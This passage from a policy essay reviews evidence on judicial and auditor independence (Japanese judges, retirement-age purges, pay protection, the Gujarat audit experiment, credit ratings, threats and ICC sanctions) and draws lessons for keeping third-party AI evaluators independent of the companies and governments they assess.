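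Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, asked whether judges who ruled against the party's interests had worse careers. One of their tests used 25 district court opinions on whether Japan's armed forces, or the American bases there, violated the constitution's ban on "war potential". The judges who signed the three opinions that found a violation spent about four fewer years of the next decade in prestigious posts than judges with similar seniority, education, productivity and earlier postings. They were no more likely to end up in branch offices, so they appear to have been punished mainly by being denied prestigious posts. Judges who often granted injunctions against the national government also got worse posts.

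The result on the armed forces is fragile. It rests on 50 observations and three dissenting opinions, and it lost significance in one of the three alternative versions that Ramseyer and Rasmusen tried. They also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and make significance easier to reach. Japanese panels do not disclose dissents, so a judge who privately voted for the government may appear in the data as one who defied it.

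Ramseyer and Rasmusen also claimed that judges who had joined a left-wing lawyers' group were promoted more slowly. *Measuring Judicial Independence Reconsidered* (2015) challenges that claim, using a corrected version of their data and a method that accounts for judges who died, retired early or never reached the post in question. In the new analysis, left-wing judges faced no discrimination in the timing of promotion. This result does not affect the evidence about rulings on the armed forces, but it weakens the broader claim that judges' careers suffered because of their political affiliations.

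Scholars also disagree about whether politicians or senior judges were in charge. The legal scholar John Haley, whom Ramseyer and Rasmusen quote, believes that politicians largely ignored the courts and that the judges who ran them worked hard to keep it that way. Perhaps senior judges were enforcing their own preferences, or trying to keep politicians from interfering more directly. The difference might not have mattered much to a young judge hoping for a post in Tokyo. District courts issued 20 reported injunctions against the government between 1971 and 1980, but only 17 in the following seventeen years. Judges may have learned that such orders could hurt their careers, although plaintiffs may also have stopped asking for them.

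Employees on an AI company's safety team are in a similar position, because the company can keep a promise not to fire them for their findings and still decide whom to promote.

### Removing judges, one at a time or all at once

Argentina's constitution gave Supreme Court justices life tenure, but new governments repeatedly replaced them anyway. A justice who wanted to keep the job had to consider the next government as well as the current one. *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (Helmke 2002) examined the court's rulings from 1976 to 1995 and found that justices increasingly ruled against weakened governments as those governments neared the end of their time in office, even under the military dictatorship that fell in 1983. The study covers only a few changes of government, and a collapsing government may do more that deserves to lose in court. Still, some of the justices who ruled against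 those in power may have been trying to keep their jobs under the next government.

Governments can also remove judges without accusing them of anything. In 2012 Hungary cut the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 within a year, including many court presidents. The European Court of Justice ruled in November 2012 that the change was unlawful age discrimination. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and judges who returned were not guaranteed their old leadership positions.

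Poland tried something similar in 2018, when it lowered the retirement age on its Supreme Court from 70 to 65. The law covered about a third of the judges, including the court's president, whose six-year constitutional term had not expired. Poland's head of state could allow individual judges to stay, so judges whose jobs had been secure now needed something like reappointment to serve past 65. This time the European Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law while it considered the case, and the judges went back to work. In June 2019 it ruled against both the lower age for sitting judges and the head of state's discretion. The speed of the remedy mattered because the Polish judges returned before the government could entrench their replacements, whereas the Hungarian ruling came after much of the damage was done.

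Under a constitutional reform of September 2024, Mexican voters elected all nine members of a smaller Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges on June 1, 2025. Sitting judges could run, but those whose posts were on the ballot lost them if they didn't run or were defeated. Turnout was about 13%. Observers from the Organization of American States noted that the nine winning Supreme Court candidates matched the names on printed voting guides that had circulated before the election. When few people vote and the ballot has thousands of unfamiliar names, whoever can organize a list of candidates has a great deal of power over who becomes a judge.

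The reform limits Supreme Court members to one term but lets lower federal judges run again after nine years. It also created an elected disciplinary tribunal that can dismiss judges, who cannot appeal its decisions. Lower judges now have to please both the organizers who can turn out voters and the tribunal. It is too early to measure how this affects their rulings, but the American evidence suggests the effect will depend on how competitive the next elections are.

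### One term or several?

If the hope of reappointment influences judges' decisions, one remedy is to limit judges to a single term. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve one term of up to twelve years. The European Court of Human Rights switched from renewable six-year terms to single nine-year terms in 2010.

The American evidence gives this remedy some support. Washington's retiring judges showed no sentencing cycle. LSE's *State supreme court justices are more likely to reverse death penalty sentences* (2014) reports that insecure justices tended to make the popular decision in death penalty cases when they could run again. In their final terms, they were more likely to cast unpopular votes, even under the most threatening electoral conditions. Together with Shepherd's less decisive result, these findings suggest that judges rule more freely when they cannot serve another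 term.

However, these judges were old, or at least leaving the bench, and most would not need another job, whereas a 40-year-old AI evaluator on a single six-year term would. Ending renewal would remove the government's hold over that evaluator but might strengthen the hold of an AI company that could offer the next job. A single term is therefore likely to work best for people late in their careers, or with a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have tested, though the judicial studies don't test either arrangement.

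Short single terms also create frequent vacancies, and Pakistan's experience suggests that whoever fills vacancies can change the rulings without pressuring anyone. Longer terms that end in different years would make it harder for one government to choose the whole body, but a bad appointment would last longer.

### The case for accountability

American states began electing judges partly to make them more independent. Mississippi was the first to elect all of its judges, in 1832, and 24 of the 34 states did so by 1865. Shepherd recounts that many reformers distrusted judges who owed their jobs to governors and legislatures. David Davis, a delegate to Illinois's constitutional convention, preferred judges who were "weather-cocks of public sentiment" to judges who were instruments of the politicians they were supposed to restrain. Shepherd's results suggest that he had a point, because judges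 who need politicians to reappoint them are careful about cases that matter to politicians, much as elected judges are careful about cases that matter to voters.

Defenders of elections also worry that judges who answer to nobody will become lazy, prejudiced or out of touch. A sentencing cycle, in which judges give longer sentences as an election approaches, doesn't prove these defenders wrong, because it doesn't show whether the shorter or the longer sentences were right. In American surveys between 1972 and 2006, 82.8% of respondents thought their local courts were not harsh enough on criminals. If those respondents were right, judges sentence better when an election is near.

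But voters' opinions depend heavily on what they have read. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment in which almost everyone who saw a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Among people who read a detailed account of the court proceedings, a much smaller proportion thought the sentence too lenient. Voters may therefore hold a judge to account for the newspaper's version of a case. AI evaluators could face the same problem if politicians or company boards judged them by headlines about their findings without looking at the tests.

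Laziness and decline are more serious objections to secure tenure. Ash and MacLeod found that mandatory retirement improved the performance of American state supreme courts, so judges can evidently stay too long. Career incentives also get judges to work. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1997), in *Judicial Independence in a Civil Law Regime*, followed 276 Japanese judges and found that the system strongly rewarded the most productive. In *The Case for Managed Judges*, they defend the system as a source of uniform and predictable law that does trivial political harm. That defense is reasonable for routine cases, which are most of what courts do, but less convincing for the few cases the government badly wants to win, when people most need an independent judge.

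Electing judges does not eliminate prejudice either. After accounting for each judge's general severity, Huber and Gordon found that Pennsylvania's elected judges favored sentences 2.7 months longer for nonwhite defendants than for comparable white ones. Dippel and Poyker found that sentencing in Pennsylvania varied more with the election cycle for minority defendants than for others, although the difference was not statistically significant. They also cite work by Claire Lim suggesting that having to seek re-election may deter some highly qualified people from becoming judges.

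In Pakistan, judges appointed by the commission decided cases faster than those appointed by the president and relied less on technicalities. This shows that judges can rule against the government more often without becoming slower or more careless. Both groups had the same job security, so the comparison can't show whether secure judges work harder.

Judges can be held accountable without anyone deciding whether to renew a particular judge. A fixed retirement age limits how long judges serve after their abilities decline, and it doesn't let a governor single out a critic, provided that politicians cannot change the age for judges already in office. Appeals correct mistakes without putting the judge's job at risk. An AI institute could similarly have outside experts repeat a sample of its tests and publish any errors, which would expose careless work without giving a minister or a company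 a say in whether the tester stays.

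## Does it matter who pays the judge or the inspector?

A government that cannot dismiss a judge may still be able to cut the judge's pay. In *The Federalist 79* (1788), Hamilton ranked fixed pay second only to permanent tenure as a support for judges' independence, because "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Some American states had already promised their judges permanent salaries, but Hamilton complained that the promises were too vague to stop legislatures from evading them.

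The US Constitution lets Congress raise a federal judge's pay but not cut it while the judge is in office, a protection known as salary insulation. Hamilton explained that raises were allowed because judges serve for life, and a salary that was generous at first could become inadequate as money lost its value. Presidents serve only four-year terms, and the Constitution forbids both raises and cuts during a term.

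Protecting a judge's salary is different from making it large. If a government can cut a large salary at will, it can put strong pressure on the judge by threatening to do so. It can't make that threat if the salary is protected, even if the salary is modest.

### What a ban on pay cuts leaves open

Congress can still refuse judges a raise, but only before the raise takes effect. In the late 1970s it blocked scheduled raises four years in a row, and in *United States v. Will* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court found two of the four laws unconstitutional. *Getting What You Pay For* (Entin, 2011) explains that those two became law too late. Each raise took effect on October 1, the start of the government's financial year. The 1978 law was valid because the president signed it on September 30, but the president had signed the 1976 law on October 1, a few hours after that year's raise took effect.

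Inflation can also reduce the real value of federal judges' pay, even though Congress may not cut their salaries. Between 1969 and 1999 the pay of federal district judges rose by 253% while consumer prices rose by 363%, so it lost about 24% of its purchasing power. A 1989 law promised judges regular cost-of-living raises, but Congress blocked four of them during the 1990s, and a federal appeals court allowed it to do so. Illinois, however, had made future cost-of-living adjustments part of judges' salaries in 1990, and its supreme court ruled that the state constitution barred the state from taking them back later. The founders of an AI institute could copy Illinois by writing an inflation adjustment into the salary itself.

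Gur-Arie and Wheeler report in *Judicial Independence in the United States* that judges complain about their pay but do not accuse Congress of withholding raises to retaliate for rulings. Still, a judge who hopes for a raise has some reason to keep legislators happy, and the Constitution's framers debated that risk at length before deciding to allow raises.

European law allows some cuts to judges' pay. In *Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses v Tribunal de Contas* (2018), the European Court of Justice upheld pay cuts at Portugal's Court of Auditors, which reviews public spending and whose members count as judges. From October 2014 Portugal cut public salaries above €1,500 a month by 3.5% to 10% to reduce its budget deficit, and a judges' union sued on the members' behalf. The European court agreed that adequate pay is as essential to independence as protection from removal. It allowed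 the cuts because they were limited and temporary, and because they applied to ministers, members of parliament and soldiers as well as judges, so nobody could see them as an attack on the Court of Auditors.

The same court's 2025 judgment on judges' pay in Poland and Lithuania set out a fuller test. The rules for setting pay must be objective, foreseeable, stable and transparent. The pay must be high enough in relation to the country's average salary, though it may be lower than what other lawyers earn. Any freeze or cut must serve a general public interest, must not in principle single out judges, and must be necessary, proportionate and temporary. Judges must also be able to challenge the freeze or cut in court.

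Portugal's cuts would have been illegal under the American rule, which forbids cutting judges' pay even when Congress cuts other officials' pay too. The American rule leaves less room for argument, but it does little to protect pay from inflation. The European rule covers freezes as well as cuts, and a government short of money might accept it more readily for an AI institute. Both rules protect only salaries, so a director whose pay was safe could still lose the budget for computers and staff.

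### Does higher pay make judges better?

Researchers have little direct evidence that protecting judges' salaries changes their rulings. The worldwide comparison of constitutions found no significant effect from a ban on pay cuts alone, and studies of individual judges have mostly examined whether higher pay attracts, keeps or motivates them.

Anderson and Helland's *How Much Should Judges Be Paid?* used the large differences in judges' pay among American states from 1977 to 2007. Better-paid appellate judges were slightly less likely to leave, and higher salaries had a small effect on the backgrounds of those who joined. In a more limited analysis, trial judges in California were far more sensitive to pay. These findings concern who becomes a judge and how long they stay, not whether higher pay makes judges less likely to favor the government.

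New York gave its judges a large raise after twelve years without one. *Judicial Compensation and Performance* (DeAngelo and McCannon, 2017) found that the rate at which appeals courts reversed or modified the felony convictions they reviewed fell by 4.2% after the raise. Most of the drop came from judges who were already on the bench, which suggests they worked harder or more carefully. But appeals courts may have changed too, and a conviction that survives an appeal isn't necessarily correct.

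Choi, Gulati and Posner are more skeptical in *Are Judges Overpaid?*. They argue that higher salaries should improve judging only if somebody can punish judges who perform badly, or if the appointment process reliably screens out weak candidates. Nobody can punish a federal judge merely for mediocre work, and the quality of the screening is doubtful.

Their argument implies that higher pay could make AI evaluators less independent, since most of them can lose their jobs. A high salary gives employees more to lose, so it should make them more careful if they can be fired for careless work, but more obedient if they can be fired for unwelcome findings. High pay is therefore safest when the people who benefit from lenient findings have no control over that pay.

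The U.S. Supreme Court recognized an extreme form of this problem in 1927 in *Tumey v. Ohio*, which Entin also discusses. The judge in that case collected extra fees only when he convicted a defendant. The Court ruled that a judge with such a stake in the verdict could not try the case. Private inspectors often have a similar stake, because the business they inspect chooses and pays them.

### The Gujarat experiment

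Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires its own auditor. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

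Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring and paying their own auditors. The other 233 spent two years under a different system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
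- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, returned to the plants and repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

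Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks showed that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

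The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit (39%, compared with 14% in the re-checks). The improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms, because when the same firm worked in both groups at once, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system.

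About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than control plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limits, since plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to have consequences for them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases when they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases when they exceeded it by less than half.

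The estimated reduction depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. It fell from 0.21 to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had records of heavy pollution, but the result on false reports is more certain.

### Which part of the Gujarat reform worked?

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if a central pool paid the fee. Unchecked auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

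The timing of the changes suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect of its own. When this pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, interrupting a steady decline. Something else could have changed at the same time, though. Re-checks also seem to have mattered. After the colleges' surprise visits began at control plants, auditors who had recently had a client checked reported more accurately at those plants, even though the plants still paid them.

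The reform cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300, but stress that this estimate rests on strong assumptions. They also warn that two years may be too short to see how people would adapt. For example, plants or auditors might eventually bribe the re-checkers.

AI companies have at least as much control over their evaluators as Gujarat's plants had over their auditors, but re-checking an AI evaluation is harder than re-measuring a chimney's emissions. The second team needs access to the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, and two competent teams may disagree about what counts as dangerous help. An evaluator paid by how closely its results match the re-check might also avoid unusual tests that could reveal something new.

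### Credit ratings before and after issuer-pays

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. A better grade lets the borrower, known as the issuer, pay less interest. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, an arrangement called issuer-pays, but Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. For those four years, both agencies graded many of the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

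Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. After the switch, they rose to the same level as Moody's. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bonds would not explain the change.

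S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. That reduced the issuer's interest rate by around 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. According to the version published in 2012, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality. The issuers of weaker bonds had the most to gain from a generous rating.

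This is good evidence that the source of the money changed the ratings, but it comes from one switch by one company. It also doesn't show which ratings were right. S&P might have been too strict when investors paid, in which case the switch would have made its ratings more accurate.

By the 2000s the agencies were also rating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), complicated products built from bundles of loans, including many mortgages. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a single agency, where the staff who monitored existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented staff who issued the ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Moody's employees later testified that after the company went public, it encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share. Flawed models and a housing bubble also contributed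 to the agencies' failures, so the 2008 crash is weaker evidence that it matters who pays than the comparison from the 1970s.

PPI, an American think tank, argues that the issuer-pays model still gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among mortgage securities and CDOs in the financial crisis, products with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That means the agencies could tell better products from worse ones. But they could have ranked the products correctly while rating every one two grades too high, and an investor who relied on the grade itself would have lost money.

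Investors can also prefer an inaccurate rating. Some must hold highly rated bonds but want the higher interest that riskier bonds pay, so they benefit when a risky bond gets a generous rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes research in which participants' ratings leaned toward their investor client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a poor rating.

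An AI evaluator that refuses company money still depends on other funders. A donor who fears AI may welcome alarming results, and a government promoting its AI industry may welcome reassuring ones. Taking money from several funders who hope for different results would reduce the risk that funding influences the findings, as would a pooled fund whose contributors cannot choose the evaluator.

Payment for other services can matter as much as the fee for the rating. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* notes that after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 severely restricted the other services that American auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Income from other services still gives rating agencies a conflict of interest. An AI evaluator could have the same conflict if it also sold advice on how to pass to the companies it evaluates.

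### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a new model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator can report this plainly or soften the finding enough for the company to release the model on schedule. The figures below are invented to show how the parts of the Gujarat reform fit together.

Future contracts with the company would bring the evaluator $300,000 in profit. The chance of getting them is 90% after a softened report and 40% after an honest one, so softening the report adds 50% of $300,000, or $150,000, in expected profit. The company would also buy $80,000 of profitable consulting from a friendly evaluator. There is a 5% chance that somebody will expose the softened report and the evaluator will lose $1 million in business, which is an expected loss of $50,000. The expected gain from softening the report is therefore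 $150,000 + $80,000 − $50,000 = $180,000.

Random assignment removes the first amount, because the company no longer decides who gets the next contract. A fixed fee from a central pool, with a ban on other payments from the company, removes the second. If a second team re-checks 20% of reports and always notices a softened finding, the chance of exposure rises from 5% to 20%, and the expected loss rises from $50,000 to $200,000.

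| Arrangement | Future contracts | Consulting | Expected loss from exposure | Net gain from softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | $150,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $180,000 |
| Random assignment only | $0 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Fixed fee only | $150,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Re-checks only | $150,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| All three | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | −$200,000 |

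With these figures, no single change makes an honest report more profitable than a softened one, but any two do. The third is still useful because a company could secretly pay the $80,000 anyway. An evaluator with random assignment and a fixed fee would then gain $30,000 by softening its report, as before. Adding re-checks would turn that gain into a loss of $120,000.

The result depends heavily on the $1 million penalty. Gujarat's regulator could take away an auditor's certificate. If nobody could impose a similar penalty on an AI evaluator, and clients didn't mind a softened report, more re-checks would make little difference.

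### Bias without dishonesty

Few evaluators would make such a calculation deliberately, but the money may influence them anyway. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in a 2002 article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, that conscious corruption is only part of the problem. As Duflo and colleagues summarize this research, auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests.

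AI evaluations involve many judgment calls that this kind of bias can affect. An evaluator might have to decide whether a model's incomplete instructions would really help a novice, whether an attack failed because the safeguards are strong or because the testers ran out of time, and whether one alarming answer was a fluke. Each decision in the company's favor could be reasonable. But an evaluator who likes the company's staff and hopes to work with them again may resolve most of the doubtful cases that way, and so write a reassuring report that contains no false statements.

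Gujarat is a poor test of this theory, because many of its auditors seem to have made up readings. Better incentives can stop people from inventing numbers, but it is less clear that they can correct a judgment the evaluator sincerely believes. An evaluator who sees no bias in their own work won't expect a re-check to find any.

Rechecks can still help, because a second team can find a mistake without having to prove that anyone was dishonest. That team must not depend on the same client, or it may share the bias. Paying evaluators for accuracy helps in a similar way, by giving them a reason to look for errors in their own favorable judgments.

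Rotating evaluators between companies would limit their attachment to any one company, but it would waste expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Frontier AI systems are at least as hard to learn, and an embedded evaluator would spend that time working alongside the people whose judgment it is supposed to check.

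## Can threats change a verdict, and what protects against them?

An official who refuses a bribe keeps what they already had, but one who defies a threat may lose their savings, reputation or life. Colombian drug cartels used both on judges, offering them *plata o plomo* (silver or lead), which meant they would be paid if they left the cartel alone and shot if they didn't.

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models that choice mathematically. The punishment in the model can be violence, but it can also be a lawsuit or a smear campaign, which politicians complain about even in peaceful countries.

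### When an official gives in

In the model, an official earns a salary *w*, and a pressure group wants a favor from the official. Granting it would leave the official worse off by an amount *c*, which combines a bad conscience, the trouble of keeping the secret and the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p*. An official who gives in ends up with *w* + *b* − *c*, and one who refuses ends up with *w* − *p*. The official therefore does at least as well by giving in whenever *b* ≥ *c* − *p*, so each extra dollar's worth of threatened punishment lowers the bribe the group needs to offer by a dollar.

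Some officials will refuse any offer, because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them. The group can't tell in advance which officials will refuse, so it must be ready to carry out its threats.

Suppose the official earns $150,000 and giving in would cost her the equivalent of $100,000. A group that can only bribe her must pay $100,000. If it can also threaten her with harm that she would pay $50,000 to avoid, a $50,000 bribe is enough. The table shows the group's cheapest mix of bribe and threat in three invented situations. Half of officials always refuse, and the cost of punishing someone rises with the square of the harm. In the middle column, a $50,000 punishment costs the group $25,000 to carry out. In the last column, punishments cost nearly 40% less.

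| | Bribes only | Bribes and threats | Bribes and cheaper threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened punishment | $0 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Bribe | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Smallest favor worth pursuing | $100,000 | $75,000 | $60,000 |
| Value of the job to the official | $150,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |

Cheap threats lead to more corruption because they make pressure worthwhile for groups with less at stake. Such threats also make the job worse for everyone who holds it. In the last column, an official who gives in ends up with $150,000 + $20,000 − $100,000 = $70,000, and one who refuses ends up with the same amount, $150,000 − $80,000. Anyone who can earn more than that elsewhere won't apply, so Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that the quality of officials falls from *w* to *w* − *p*. They define quality as what a person could earn in private business, which leaves out people who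 take dangerous jobs from a sense of duty.

A higher salary doesn't directly make an official braver, because *w* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. But if officials caught taking bribes lose their jobs, a higher salary raises *c*, and the group has to offer more money or make worse threats. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found this pattern among politicians who had to deal with criminal groups. Those who were better paid did more to prevent corruption in public contracts and also suffered more criminal violence. The improvement came from sitting politicians changing their behavior rather than from better candidates, so the model's prediction about who is willing to serve is less well supported.

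In the model, legal immunity also protects honest officials from false charges, which a pressure group can easily use against them where courts are weak. But when courts work well, false charges usually fail, and immunity mostly helps officials who took bribes. The same trade-off applies to American bills that would shield licensed AI evaluators from lawsuits.

### Judges who faced death

Dal Bó and colleagues cite one count in which 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had received death threats. When the country's judicial employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armored cars instead of higher pay.

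In November 1985 guerrillas seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá, and nearly half of the Supreme Court's justices died in the siege and the army's assault on the building. Drug traffickers had been threatening the justices over extradition. A year later the court struck down the law approving Colombia's extradition treaty with the United States, as the traffickers wanted. But the court had a legal reason, since a minister had signed the law in place of the president, and nobody can know how the justices would have voted if they had been safe.

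The effect of threats on Colombia's mayors is clearer. In 2002 the FARC, a guerrilla army, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. Because a group doesn't need to punish officials who obey, a very effective threat may involve little violence. The number of judges murdered in a country therefore depends on how often judges resist as well as on how dangerous their enemies are.

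Italy's best-known victims, the magistrates Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, had resisted intimidation. They helped build a case that convicted hundreds of members of the Sicilian Mafia, and Italy's highest court of appeal upheld most of the convictions in January 1992. The Mafia killed Falcone that May and Borsellino in July, along with eight police guards and Falcone's wife, who was also a magistrate. The state responded by sending troops to Sicily and imposing harsher prison conditions on Mafia bosses, so these killings probably hurt the Mafia's cause.

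### Threats against American judges

Killings of federal judges are rare in the United States, but threats are common. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* (2026) counts threats by fiscal year, which starts in October. One judge can receive several.

| Financial year | Threats to federal judges | Judges threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 403 | 302 |
| 2023 | 630 | 455 |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 |
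| 2025 | 564 | 396 |
| 2026, to June 15 | 347 | 266 |

About one in ten of the roughly 2,600 active judges received a threat in the first eight and a half months of the 2026 financial year. The total number of threats in 2025 was 40% higher than in 2022 but 10% lower than in 2023, so the trend depends on the starting year. If threats continued at the same pace, 2026 would end with about 490. However, according to a judiciary budget document cited in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, security incidents that the marshals classified as significant rose 57% in 2025 and were on course to rise again. Threats may be getting more serious without becoming more numerous, or the marshals may have changed how they classify them.

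People who threaten judges seldom face charges. Good Morning America reported figures from Chief Justice John Roberts showing more than 1,000 serious threats over five years and more than 50 people charged, or about one for every 20 threats. CBS News found 126 federal prosecutions for threats in 2025, 12 of them involving judges. Investigators may not find the sender, and an ugly message isn't always a crime. Even so, in the model's terms, an anonymous threat carries very little risk for the sender.

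None of these counts covers how the threatened judges later ruled. Researchers could compare a judge's rulings before and after a threat, but threats tend to follow controversial rulings, so it would be hard to separate cause from effect. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that threats keep good people away. The Law Reporters' *Threats Against Judges' Families Are Undermining Trust and Confidence* quotes Judge Abudu, who thinks the threats are close to discouraging people from becoming judges.

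### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States cannot appoint, pay or dismiss the judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The court's 18 judges serve single nine-year terms, so they don't depend on reappointment either.

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that allows his administration to freeze the American assets of ICC officials and bars Americans from providing them services. By August 2026 the administration had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges, including the court's president, according to Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*. The administration objects that the court claims power over citizens of countries that never joined it, such as the United States and Israel. The court's founding treaty allows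 it to try such people for crimes committed on a member's territory.

The sanctions punish individual judges for their rulings. The State Department said it sanctioned Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, for a 2020 decision to allow an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. She and two other judges are challenging the sanctions against them in an American court. They state in their complaint, *Prost v. Trump* (2026), that Prost sat on that case for less than five months, in place of a colleague, and was sanctioned more than five years later.

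According to the complaint, Prost can't use credit cards even from banks outside the United States, her health insurer refuses to pay her claims, and Amazon, Google and Expedia have limited or closed her accounts. Reine Alapini-Gansou, a judge from Benin, lost her health insurance and no longer feels safe walking to work. Her son gave up plans to study law in the United States. Courthouse News' *Sanctioned for justice* describes how a friend of Judge Beti Hohler sent her a Christmas present through Amazon and then found his own accounts suspended. Secure tenure and a protected salary don't prevent this kind of harm.

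It is unclear whether the sanctions have changed any rulings. Alapini-Gansou told the report's interviewers that the sanctions had not affected the judges' dedication. Her colleague Nicolas Guillou worried more that the hundreds of people who have not been sanctioned may avoid necessary decisions out of fear. The court decides too few comparable cases to test for an effect with the statistical methods researchers have used on American sentencing.

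In October 2026 the United States announced sanctions on the entire International Criminal Court (ICC). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," according to Naharnet's *US sanctions on ICC, hours after Nobel award to former judge* (2026). The sanctions will punish companies and people who provide services to the court, but exemptions delay most of their effect for six months while the court's member states consider American demands.

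The pressure may be having some effect on the court's member states. Van den Berg (2026) reported in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that they were unlikely to agree on reforms at their annual meeting. But several diplomats said privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member countries. The sanctions could therefore change what the court is allowed to do even if every judge ignores them.

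American courts have given more protection to Americans who help the ICC than to its judges. In July 2025 a federal judge ruled that the order violated the free speech of two legal experts who advised the court, but the ruling protected only those two. Just Security explains that appeals judges in another case suggested that a foreigner acting abroad might have no such protection. The European Union has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. Supporters of the ICC want the EU to use it so that banks will keep serving the judges, but Courthouse News found that the EU still preferred diplomacy.

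Similar sanctions would probably do even more damage to an AI evaluator outside the United States, because American AI companies would have to stop giving it access to their models.

### Guards and secret addresses

Guards must prevent some attacks, but a randomized trial to measure how many would be unethical, because it would leave some threatened judges unguarded. The deaths in Italy show that guards can fail against a determined organization. They are also expensive: the American federal courts requested $920.9 million for courthouse security in the 2027 financial year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Seek More Funds to Defend Federal Judges From Threats* (2026).

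The Marshals Service, which protects American federal judges, belongs to the Justice Department, so the executive branch decides how many deputies guard the judges who rule on its policies. Fix the Court's *Document Dump* (2026) found that 223 deputies left the service in the 2024 financial year while it hired only 122. About 100 people worked full-time in the service's judicial security and protective intelligence offices, or roughly one for each federal court district. An AI institute that needed security would be safer if its guards didn't work for a minister its findings might embarrass.

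The Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act of 2022 is meant to keep attackers from finding federal judges at home. It is named after Judge Esther Salas's son. In 2020, a lawyer with a grievance against her shot him dead at the family's front door. The act bars data brokers from selling federal judges' personal information and lets judges demand that websites remove their addresses.

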